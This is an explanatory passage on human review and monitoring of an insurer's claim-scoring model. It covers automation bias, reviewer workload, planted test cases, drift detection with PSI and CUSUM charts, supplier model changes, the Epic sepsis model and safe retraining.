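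Suppose the insurer bought a poor model, gave each clerk 300 claims a day and told complaining customers that a person had made every decision. That would be true, but it would hide the two most damaging decisions, which were buying the model and setting the workload. Spatola (2026) calls this kind of oversight "procedural theater" in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*.

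One reply is that organisations can design human review well and test whether it works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* points out that drivers have successfully taken over from autonomous cars in dangerous situations and that users easily spot many chatbot errors. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, argues that if tests show oversight fails to prevent harm, or makes it worse, nobody should rely on it.

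This reply is closer to Green's position than it may seem. Before agencies get approval to use an algorithm, he wants them to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The disagreement is mostly about what should happen when nobody has done the tests. Green would not let an agency use the system just because it promises human review, and the experiments above support him on that.

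Testing doesn't solve the problem of blame, because even reviewers who catch 90% of errors will have signed off on the other 10%. The insurer should state in writing that the managers who chose the model, the threshold and the caseload are responsible for the errors that good reviewers can be expected to miss. If its reviewers fail a test, the insurer has to fix the review or stop using the software to select claims. It can't drop the reviewers, because its policy requires a person to decide every refusal.

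### What reviewers see, and when

The insurer could show clerks p only after they record their own judgement. Sánchez proposes a similar order as good practice for doctors, but only as a hypothesis that none of the studies in that review tested.

Having reviewers judge cases before they see the score still has a practical use, because it shows how the score changes their decisions. Suppose a clerk judges 100 claims, then sees the scores and changes her mind about 12. If later investigation shows that nine changes were right and three were wrong, the score helped her, which the insurer couldn't know without her first answers.

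Judging a case before seeing the AI's output might also keep reviewers in practice. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. This was a simple comparison of two three-month periods, so a change in patients could explain some or all of the drop.

Even with the score hidden, a clerk in the insurer's system can infer that a claim probably scored high, because claims normally reach her only if their p is above the threshold. The insurer could mix in some low-scoring claims from its audit sample before paying them. Clerks would then have to read each claim without knowing why they had received it.

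Showing evidence instead of a verdict has somewhat better support. The colonoscopy software helped by marking places to look. Spatola reports finding in earlier research that people came to rely more on tools that gave direct answers, and that this reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors. But the British breast-screening result is a reason not to rely on marks alone, so a clerk should look through the whole invoice before the software highlights anything.

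Explanations are a common remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases. A control group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The last column of the table covers cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong.

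| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 30.6% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the bare answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. Among cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage, although this comparison excluded many of the cases where advice could make a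 difference. Another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured the step-by-step format.

The ranked list result is the most surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Here, when the first item on the list was wrong, they still followed it most of the time. Each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so these percentages could change a lot with other cases. An insurer that wants to show clerks several possible reasons for a suspicious score should test whether the clerks consider more than the first.

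Explaining how the system generally works may not help much either. The Parliament Magazine article describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after such an explanation. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a good reason to check.

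### Caseload, second readers and authority

A clerk who reviews 300 claims in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. At 8 minutes each, she can review 60. *Human review*, the ICO's guidance on auditing AI systems, tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload but doesn't set a number. There is good reason to expect mistakes at 96 seconds per claim, but the simulations of tired reviewers don't show how many claims a day are too many. The insurer can find out by giving the same clerks different caseloads in different weeks and comparing their accuracy.

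A second reader helps most if she doesn't know what the first one decided. About 11 of every 100 refusals by the insurer's reviewers are wrong when p is 0.30. A second reader who is 95% accurate and judges independently would find about ten of those 11. If she saw the first decision and deferred to it half the time, she would find only about five. The experiment with advice from human experts suggests such deference is a risk.

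Reviewers also need the power to disagree without being punished. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this reluctance is, but an insurer could discourage disagreement without meaning to. If managers rank clerks by claims closed per hour, the clerk who phones a plumber falls behind. Agreeing is also the safest choice for her if managers count each overruled recommendation as an error until someone proves otherwise.

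The ICO goes further and says that reviewers should be independent and able to influence decisions by senior managers. For the insurer, this could mean letting a clerk who notices a run of bad scores ask for the software to be paused. She is likely to notice the problem before it appears in the monthly figures.

### Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

The cheapest measure of a review is how often reviewers overrule the model. Suppose the model's recommendation is wrong in 50 of 1,000 reviewed cases, or 5%, and reviewers overrule it in 10, or 1%. Even if they were right every time, they caught only 10 of the 50 errors, or a fifth. In general:

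share of errors caught ≤ overrule rate / model's error rate on the reviewed cases

If four of the ten changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, the reviewers caught only six of the errors, or 12%. A high overrule rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers catch errors, because reviewers who changed 50 right answers and caught no errors would have a rate of 5%.

The insurer's software doesn't recommend refusals, so the comparable figure is how many claims the reviewers refuse. If they review 1,800 claims with a p of 0.50, about 900 are invalid. If they refuse only 600, they have caught at most two thirds of the invalid claims, and the other 300 or more cost the insurer at least 150,000 euros.

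The insurer can measure the catch rate directly by planting test cases with known answers among the real ones. Past claims that investigators have settled make good test cases once someone changes the names and dates. Suppose reviewers catch 48 of 60 planted invalid claims, or 80%. The true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 89%, so 60 is a reasonable minimum. The insurer should plant 60 valid claims as well, because wrong refusals are its more expensive mistake. Reviewing all 120 would take 16 hours, which the insurer could spread over three months.

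The insurer has assumed that reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims and miss 5% of invalid ones. If they missed 30% of invalid claims instead, the review threshold would rise from 0.217 to 0.278, and each review of a claim with a p of 0.50 would save 100 euros instead of 162.50. Over 1,800 such reviews a month, the insurer would save 112,500 euros less than it expected.

Planted cases can also show whether the score is causing the mistakes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, counted a mistake as automation bias if the trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This doesn't work for an insurer because a claim can only be paid or refused, so all reviewers who are wrong about a claim give the same answer, whether or not the score influenced them. The insurer needs a comparison group, so it could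 show an invalid claim to some reviewers with no score and to others with a p of 0.25, close to the lowest they normally see. If the first group catches 85% of such claims and the second catches 60%, the misleading score reduces the catch rate by 25 percentage points.

Reviewers should know that the insurer plants cases, but not which ones. Knowing this may make them read more carefully, which is welcome but raises the measured catch rate above what it would be without the tests. Forgeries made for a test may also be easier to spot than real ones. The insurer has to stop planted claims before they are paid and remove them from its statistics.

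Blind re-review uses real cases instead. A second reviewer decides a random sample of claims again without seeing p or the first decision, and someone investigates the claims they disagree on. If both reviewers are right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, they should disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of claims. If they disagree on 20%, each is right at most about 89% of the time, assuming they are equally accurate. Their accuracy could be lower, because a forgery that fools both reviewers produces no disagreement. Planted cases are better for finding such shared mistakes, since the right answer is known.

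The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to test whether the reviewer's input is meaningful. The insurer could have an employee submit a false claim as a customer would. This could also reveal a fault in the payment system that neither of the other tests would find, such as the software paying a claim after the clerk has refused it.

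### Records that show a review took place

An "approved" entry in the log shows only that someone used the clerk's account to approve the claim. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, distinguishes between the control an organisation promises, the mechanism that carries it out and the evidence that it operated in a particular case. An approval record may not show what information the reviewer had, whether she evaluated the case independently or why she agreed.

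The ICO asks organisations to log overrides with the reasons for them, and to record what reviewers considered in reaching their final decisions. Recording only the overrides would leave out most of the cases where automation bias could occur, since those are cases in which the reviewer agreed. For every reviewed claim, the insurer should record:

- the model version and the score on the clerk's screen
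- the documents she opened, and when
- her first judgement, if she made one before seeing the score
- anything she checked outside the file, such as what the plumber told her
- her decision, the reason for it and any later change by someone else

These records are better evidence of a poor review than of a good one. A clerk who refused a claim after 20 seconds without opening the photographs didn't review it properly, but keeping the file open for 8 minutes doesn't prove that a clerk read it. Scilife, which sells quality-management software to drug makers, makes the same point about signatures in its guide to the draft Annex 22. If one reviewer turns out to be unreliable, the insurer can also use the records to find and reopen that person's decisions, as the ICO recommends.

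In April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent the warning letter that Drapeau cites, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to the owner of a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs. During an inspection in October 2025, she had told investigators that she used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records that would comply with FDA rules. The company hadn't checked that these documents were accurate and met the rules, which the letter cites as a violation.

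The letter also describes "overreliance" on AI. The company had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which means collecting evidence that the process reliably produces drugs of the right quality. When the investigators raised this, the owner said she hadn't known validation was legally required because the AI agent had never told her.

AI was only one of the company's problems. The investigators also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released drugs without testing them for microbes. The case is weak evidence about automation bias because it didn't involve anyone reading the AI's documents and missing an error. Its importance is mainly legal. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), earlier FDA warning letters about AI concerned whether the AI product was a medical device,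 while this one concerns how a company used AI in its own work.

The company has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear everything the AI produces. Such a review might not have prevented the failure to validate the process. A reviewer can read every procedure, find no mistakes and still not notice that one is missing, unless she knows what the law requires. She needs a list of the required procedures taken from the regulations, not from the AI. The insurer's clerks similarly need their own list of what a refusal letter must contain.

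## Detecting drift and resetting the threshold

The insurer calibrated p and set its review threshold using 1,000 claims that people checked once. If later claims differ from those, the scores and the threshold can become wrong even though nobody has changed the software.

Models often get worse over time, but not always. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research that found a decline in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but notes that this figure does not estimate how many tools in use will degrade. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied, with the same 10% risk threshold, to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

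### Four things that can change

| What changes | Example | Can the insurer see it without knowing the right answers? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | A cold winter brings more burst pipes | Yes |
| The share of bad cases (label shift) | More people send the kinds of fake invoice the model already recognises | Partly: scores rise, but a new mix of honest claims can have the same effect |
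| The relation between input and answer (concept drift) | Fraudsters start sending fake invoices that look ordinary | Usually not |
| The model itself | A supplier replaces the language model that reads invoices | Yes, by running old cases again |

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites the general rule that, without the right answers, monitoring can detect only a change in the inputs. A change in the scores also reflects only a change in the inputs, because the model calculates the scores from them. If new fake invoices look like genuine ones, neither the inputs nor the scores will change.

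### The population stability index

Banks usually compare old and new inputs or scores with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the cases into bands and calculate:

PSI = Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ) × ln(bᵢ / aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the share of cases in band i when the bank built the model, and bᵢ is the share now. Suppose the insurer's claims shift towards higher scores.

| p | Before | Now | Contribution to PSI |
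|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.05 | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| 0.05 to 0.22 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Above 0.22 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By convention, a population stability index (PSI) under 0.1 means no action is needed. Yet the number of claims for review has risen from 2,000 to 3,000 a month. Reviewing all 3,000 would take 400 hours, but the staff have only 240.

The index also does not show the direction of the change. If the bands had moved to 60%, 30% and 10%, the PSI would be higher, at 0.088, although the number of reviews would have halved. The insurer should therefore count the claims above its threshold every day as well as calculating the index.

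### Where the alarm levels come from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the customary thresholds for the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 book by Lewis. In Lewis's example, a PSI from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the model needs rebuilding. Lewis did not derive these thresholds from the sample size or from the harm a shift would do.

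Statisticians have since worked out how much the index varies by chance. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the result for two samples of n and m cases in B bands. If nothing has changed, the PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m). With the insurer's three bands, chance alone would push the PSI above these levels one time in 20:

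| Claims in each sample | PSI exceeded by chance one time in 20 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.0012 |

The insurer's PSI of 0.063 could easily be due to chance with 100 claims in each sample, but with 10,000 in each, it is about 50 times what chance would explain. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in each sample. With 200 in each, the PSI detected a simulated shift only 32% of the time.

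Potgieter and colleagues show that a fixed level can work badly in small samples. In simulations with 50 cases and ten bands, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of trials although nothing had changed. They also criticise it for almost never reaching 0.25 with 500 cases and a true shift of 0.1. That is less of a fault, since the PSI should be roughly 0.1 in a large sample with a true shift of 0.1. The main problem is that nobody has shown why 0.25 is the right level.

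Replacing the customary levels with a significance test creates the opposite problem in large samples. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a bank comparing two samples of 100,000 customers, between which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The change is highly statistically significant (p = 0.0015) but would have almost no practical importance.

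Potgieter and colleagues instead propose testing whether any band has moved by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, such as five percentage points. The insurer can base its tolerance on workload. Each extra percentage point of claims above the threshold adds 100 reviews a month, which take about 13 hours.

### Two explanations for the same scores

The insurer now knows that more claims have high scores, but not why. A cold winter may have brought more of the claims that were always doubtful, such as those for old pipes, in which case p is still right for each claim. Or there may be more invalid claims of the same kinds as before. If the overall share of invalid claims rose from 14.6% to about 32%, the bands would move to 41%, 29% and 30%, which is nearly the same result.

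| | More doubtful claims | More invalid claims of the same kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid overall | 19% | 32% |
| Invalid when p is 0.02 | 2% | 5% |
| Invalid when p is 0.12 | 12% | 27% |
| Invalid when p is 0.50 | 50% | 74% |
| Claims worth reviewing each month | 3,000 | About 5,900 |

If there are just more doubtful claims, the insurer needs more reviewers and can leave the scores alone. If invalid claims have become more common, the scores are too low, and the middle group is now worth reviewing too.

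Unlike the PSI, the reviewers' findings can distinguish between these explanations. If reviewers find that 74% of the claims scored 0.50 are invalid, the insurer will know within days that p needs correcting.

### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can replace a language model without telling its customers. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that monitoring software error rates won't catch this. The service still returns answers, though they may differ from those the old model gave.

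*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) suggests that such changes are common. For more than four months, researchers sent hourly requests to 189 language model services from ten providers and compared the probabilities the models gave to a single token. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services. All but three involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download their files. The changes remain unconfirmed because two providers declined to give details, although one of them said it made changes regularly.

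If the supplier withholds token probabilities, a customer can compare the output text instead. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a statistical test that compares text collected at different times. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) aims to detect changes at minimal cost. The text can also change because the supplier has altered the instructions it adds to each request, even if the model is the same.

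When the model changes, the insurer still needs to check whether its decisions have changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes running a fixed set of cases through both versions and measuring the share whose outcome differs. If the insurer keeps 500 old claims for this purpose and 15 of them move from payment to review, the difference is 3%. People should look at those 15, because the new outcomes may be better. The insurer should also run the same version twice, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. If 2% of outcomes differ between those two runs, a 3% difference between versions is weak evidence that the new version decides differently.

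This measure does not detect changes in content that leave the outcome the same, such as a payment letter that now cites the wrong clause, so the insurer needs to score the letters separately.

### Results that arrive late or never

The most direct way to detect drift is to compare decisions with actual outcomes, but those can take a long time to become known. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), banks learn of most credit card fraud within days, while insurers may wait months or years for the outcome of a claim. In consumer credit, the wait is 12 to 36 months.

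The insurer never finds out whether some claims were valid. If it pays a fake invoice, the fraudster won't report it. The insurer's reviewers find out quickly whether a claim is valid, but they see only claims with high scores. Statisticians call the reviewers' answers selective labels, because the model's decisions determine which claims are checked.

Suppose fraudsters start sending invoices that look ordinary, and 240 more invalid claims a month get a p of 0.02. The 5,000 claims with that score now include 340 invalid ones (6.8%) instead of 100 (2%). The error rate among all 8,000 automatic payments rises from 5.75% to 8.75%, which costs another 120,000 euros a month. But the reviewers still find that half of the claims scored 0.50 are invalid, as predicted, so a report based only on reviewed claims would show a perfectly calibrated model.

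### Estimating errors from the scores

An organisation can estimate its error rate before it learns which decisions were wrong. The simplest method is to add up the calibrated risks. When the insurer's score bands shifted to 40%, 30% and 30%, it had 7,000 claims left to pay automatically, 4,000 with a p of 0.02 and 3,000 with a p of 0.12. The expected number of invalid claims among them is 80 + 360 = 440, or 6.3%.

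Another method, importance weighting, gives more weight to the earlier checked claims that resemble the new ones. Suppose 12% of automatic payments for old houses were wrong, compared with 4% for other homes. If old houses' share of payments has since grown from 20% to 40%, the estimated error rate rises from 5.6% to 7.2%.

Both estimates assume that similar claims are as likely to be invalid as before. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this the common assumption of such methods. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lets the share of bad cases change along with a few of the inputs, but still has to assume limits on what else can change. *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023) notes that earlier research established that no method can estimate accuracy reliably without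 assumptions about the shift.

The new fake invoices break the assumption. Adding up the scores would still give an error rate of 5.75% when the true rate is 8.75%. These estimates help predict the effect of a cold winter, but they can't show that fraudsters have found a way past the model.

### Auditing the automatic payments

Auditing a sample of the automatic payments can reveal the new invoices, and an investigation provides an answer within days, so there is no need to wait for a complaint or a court case.

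The number of claims to audit depends on how large a rise the insurer needs to detect. Let e₀ be the old error rate and e₁ the new one. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the sample size is approximately:

n = [1.645√(e₀(1 − e₀)) + 0.84√(e₁(1 − e₁))]² / (e₁ − e₀)²

Detecting a rise from 5.75% to 8.75% takes n = 428 audits. They require 57 hours and cost 10,700 euros, far less than the 120,000 euros a month that the new invoices cost. Detecting a rise half as large would take about 1,600 audits, or 214 hours.

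The insurer can check some claims more often than others if it weights the results. Suppose it audits 350 of 7,000 small payments and 200 of 1,000 large ones. Each small payment in the sample stands for 20 payments and each large one for five. If it finds 14 errors among the small payments and 20 among the large ones, it would estimate 14 × 20 + 20 × 5 = 380 errors in 8,000 payments (4.75%). Dividing the 34 errors by the 550 audits would give 6.2%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents large payments.

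If the insurer takes the 57 hours from its reviewers' 240, it will miss invalid claims that they would have caught. It should budget for audits separately, or it will be tempted to drop them whenever the review queue grows.

### Control charts

Audit results go up and down by chance, so the insurer needs a rule for when to act. A control chart plots each result against limits based on normal variation.

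Suppose the insurer audits 100 automatic payments a week. At the old error rate, it expects 5.75 errors. If the alarm limit is three standard errors above that, or 12.7, it takes at least 13 errors to trigger an alarm. At the new error rate of 8.75%, that would happen only about one week in ten.

A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) responds sooner to a small, lasting rise because it adds up the evidence from several weeks:

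Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 7.25)

Here xₜ is the number of errors found in week t, and 7.25 is halfway between the old and new averages. The total grows when errors are frequent and returns to zero when they are not. Suppose the insurer sets the alarm at 6.

| Week | Errors in 100 audits | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 9 | 7.00 |

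No single week comes close to 13 errors, but the running total passes 6 in week five. A lower alarm level would detect drift sooner but cause more false alarms. The insurer can simulate a few years of normal results to see how often each level would cause a false alarm.

Medical researchers have tried the same charts on clinical AI, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. It helps to monitor the same unit of decision every time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that a model's AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. A hospital that switched from the first method to the second would see the AUROC drop even if the model performed as well as before.

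### Drift or poor transfer: the Epic sepsis model

A model can also perform badly from its first day in a new place, which is poor transfer rather than drift. The Epic Sepsis Model has had both problems. Hundreds of US hospitals have used it to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, much lower than the developer had reported. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

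This looks mostly like poor transfer. The study covered a single period, so it can't show that the model had once worked better in Michigan. One of the researchers explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the developer, Epic Systems, defined the onset of sepsis differently than they did, relying on billing codes. Some drift is also possible, because Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model on data from 2013 to 2015.

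The better example of drift came in April 2020, when the Michigan hospital switched off the alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that COVID-19 had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, because fevers now often had another cause.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, measured the effect on workload. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. A PSI calculated from the shares of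 patients with and without alerts would have been about 0.10, barely reaching the customary level for investigation.

A newer version of the model ranks patients much better, but its threshold doesn't transfer between health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it on local data. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold.

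### What to do after an alarm

The first step is to confirm that something real has changed. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone for marketing, every customer looks riskier even though nobody's risk has changed. The insurer should look for the same kind of fault, such as a new version of the claim form that leaves a field empty. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI in use, tracked missing and late data alongside accuracy to catch such faults.

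While it investigates, the insurer can review more of the affected claims. If the alarm concerns plumbers' invoices of a certain style, those can go to people while the other claims proceed normally. Once it knows the cause, the response depends on what changed:

| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| More doubtful claims | Keep p and the threshold, and add reviewers |
| More invalid claims of the same kinds | Recalibrate p |
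| New fake invoices that look ordinary | Send suspect invoices to people, then give the model information that reveals them |
| A new version from the supplier | Return to the old version, or test the new one before using it |

*Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends starting with the simplest correction, changing the intercept, which adds the same amount to every claim's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If invalid claims of the same kinds have risen to 32% of the total, that amount is 1.02. Adding it turns scores of 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50 into 0.05, 0.27 and 0.74, which match the true rates. If one correction doesn't fit all the scores, the insurer can also change the slope, and then retrain part or all of the model.

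The cost-based threshold stays at 0.217 because it depends only on the costs and the reviewers' accuracy. The middle group's p has risen from 0.12 to 0.27, so those claims are now above the threshold and qualify for review. The insurer has to recompute the threshold only if the costs or its reviewers' accuracy have changed, or if it set the threshold from an error limit or from available time.

Recalibration doesn't help with the new fake invoices. It would raise p from 0.02 to 0.068 for all 5,000 claims in that group, genuine and fake alike. All would stay below the threshold, and the insurer would keep losing 120,000 euros a month. If the insurer had promised to keep errors under 5%, it would have to stop paying that group automatically. Either way, the model needs new information that separates the fake invoices from the genuine ones, such as whether the plumber's company exists.

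When only doubtful claims have increased, the insurer should try to find the extra 160 hours of reviewer time before it raises the threshold. Raising the threshold until the workload fits the existing hours would leave 1,200 claims with a p of 0.50 unreviewed each month and lose about 195,000 euros in savings.

### Testing a replacement in parallel

Before a new model takes over, it can score live claims while the old one still makes the decisions. This is standard practice at large payment processors, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*.

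The insurer can compare the two models by checking a sample of the claims on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 400 of 10,000 claims. The other 9,600 have the same outcome whichever model the insurer uses, so they can't show which is better. Checking a random 100 of the 400 takes 13 hours. This comparison doesn't detect mistakes that both models make, so the audits have to continue.

Sometimes the right response is to withdraw the model. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop levels in advance. The insurer might investigate if audits show an error rate of 7% and stop automatic payments at 10%. It also needs a plan for handling claims after that, because reviewing all 10,000 would take 1,333 hours a month. It could pay small invoices under a simple rule, review the rest in order of urgency and warn customers about delays.

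### Controlling changes to the model

A correction can cause new errors, so an organisation should control changes as carefully as it tests the original model. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends locking the version of each release, recording the data and software behind it, and reassessing performance after any change to the model, a threshold or the mapping of inputs. The insurer should also keep the previous version ready so it can switch back.

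Repeating a full approval process for each update can discourage useful corrections. US medical device makers can avoid this by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, when they first apply to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) describes the first final guidance, from December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August.

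According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should cover:

- the planned changes
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

For example, the maker of a retinal screening tool might write a plan to retrain it for a new camera. The plan would specify the test images, the required accuracy, and how the maker would handle the risk of worse results on the old camera. A change outside the plan, such as screening for a different disease, could need a new application. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance is not legally binding. It covers device manufacturers, not every hospital or insurer that uses AI.

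The insurer could still borrow the idea. Its plan might let analysts recalibrate p whenever they have 1,000 newly checked claims, provided that the recalibrated p has a lower Brier score than the old one on claims they didn't use to recalibrate it. A manager would approve the result. The plan wouldn't cover letting the software refuse claims, however good the new scores were. Such a plan makes routine corrections faster, but it can't cover a change that nobody foresaw.

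### Retraining on reviewers' decisions

Retraining the model on reviewers' decisions can reinforce its errors. Suppose the insurer labels each reviewed claim with the reviewer's decision and every automatically paid claim as valid. In a normal month, 460 of the automatically paid claims are invalid, so the new model learns that claims like those are safe and gives them an even lower p. If the insurer tests the new model against the same labels, the model will appear to make almost no errors on automatic payments.

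Training only on reviewed claims doesn't solve this. About half of those claims are invalid, compared with 14.6% of all claims, and few resemble the ones the software pays automatically. A model trained on them would have little basis for predicting whether other claims are valid.

Retraining on reviewers' decisions also teaches the model their mistakes. At 95% accuracy, 90 of 1,800 monthly decisions are wrong. Random errors mostly add noise, but if reviewers wrongly refuse 15% of valid claims from customers writing in a second language, compared with 5% for everyone else, the retrained model will score those customers higher and send more of their claims to the same reviewers.

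In medicine, acting on a prediction can change the outcome. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the records may count a useful alert as a false alarm. Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The 2026 validation of the Epic model identified suspected infection partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, which an alert could prompt, and the researchers warn that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation with intensive care data in which using a model to guide care could impair its later performance and that of other models.

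The insurer's audit sample is the best protection against these distortions, because neither the score nor a reviewer's suspicion determined which paid claims were checked. If the insurer audits 400 of 8,000 automatic payments, each audited claim should count 20 times in training because it represents 20 payments. For the reviewed claims, the insurer should use the result of an investigation or appeal where it has one, and blind re-review for a random sample of the rest. It should also keep some audited claims out of the training data, to test the new model on answers that came from neither the old model nor its reviewers.
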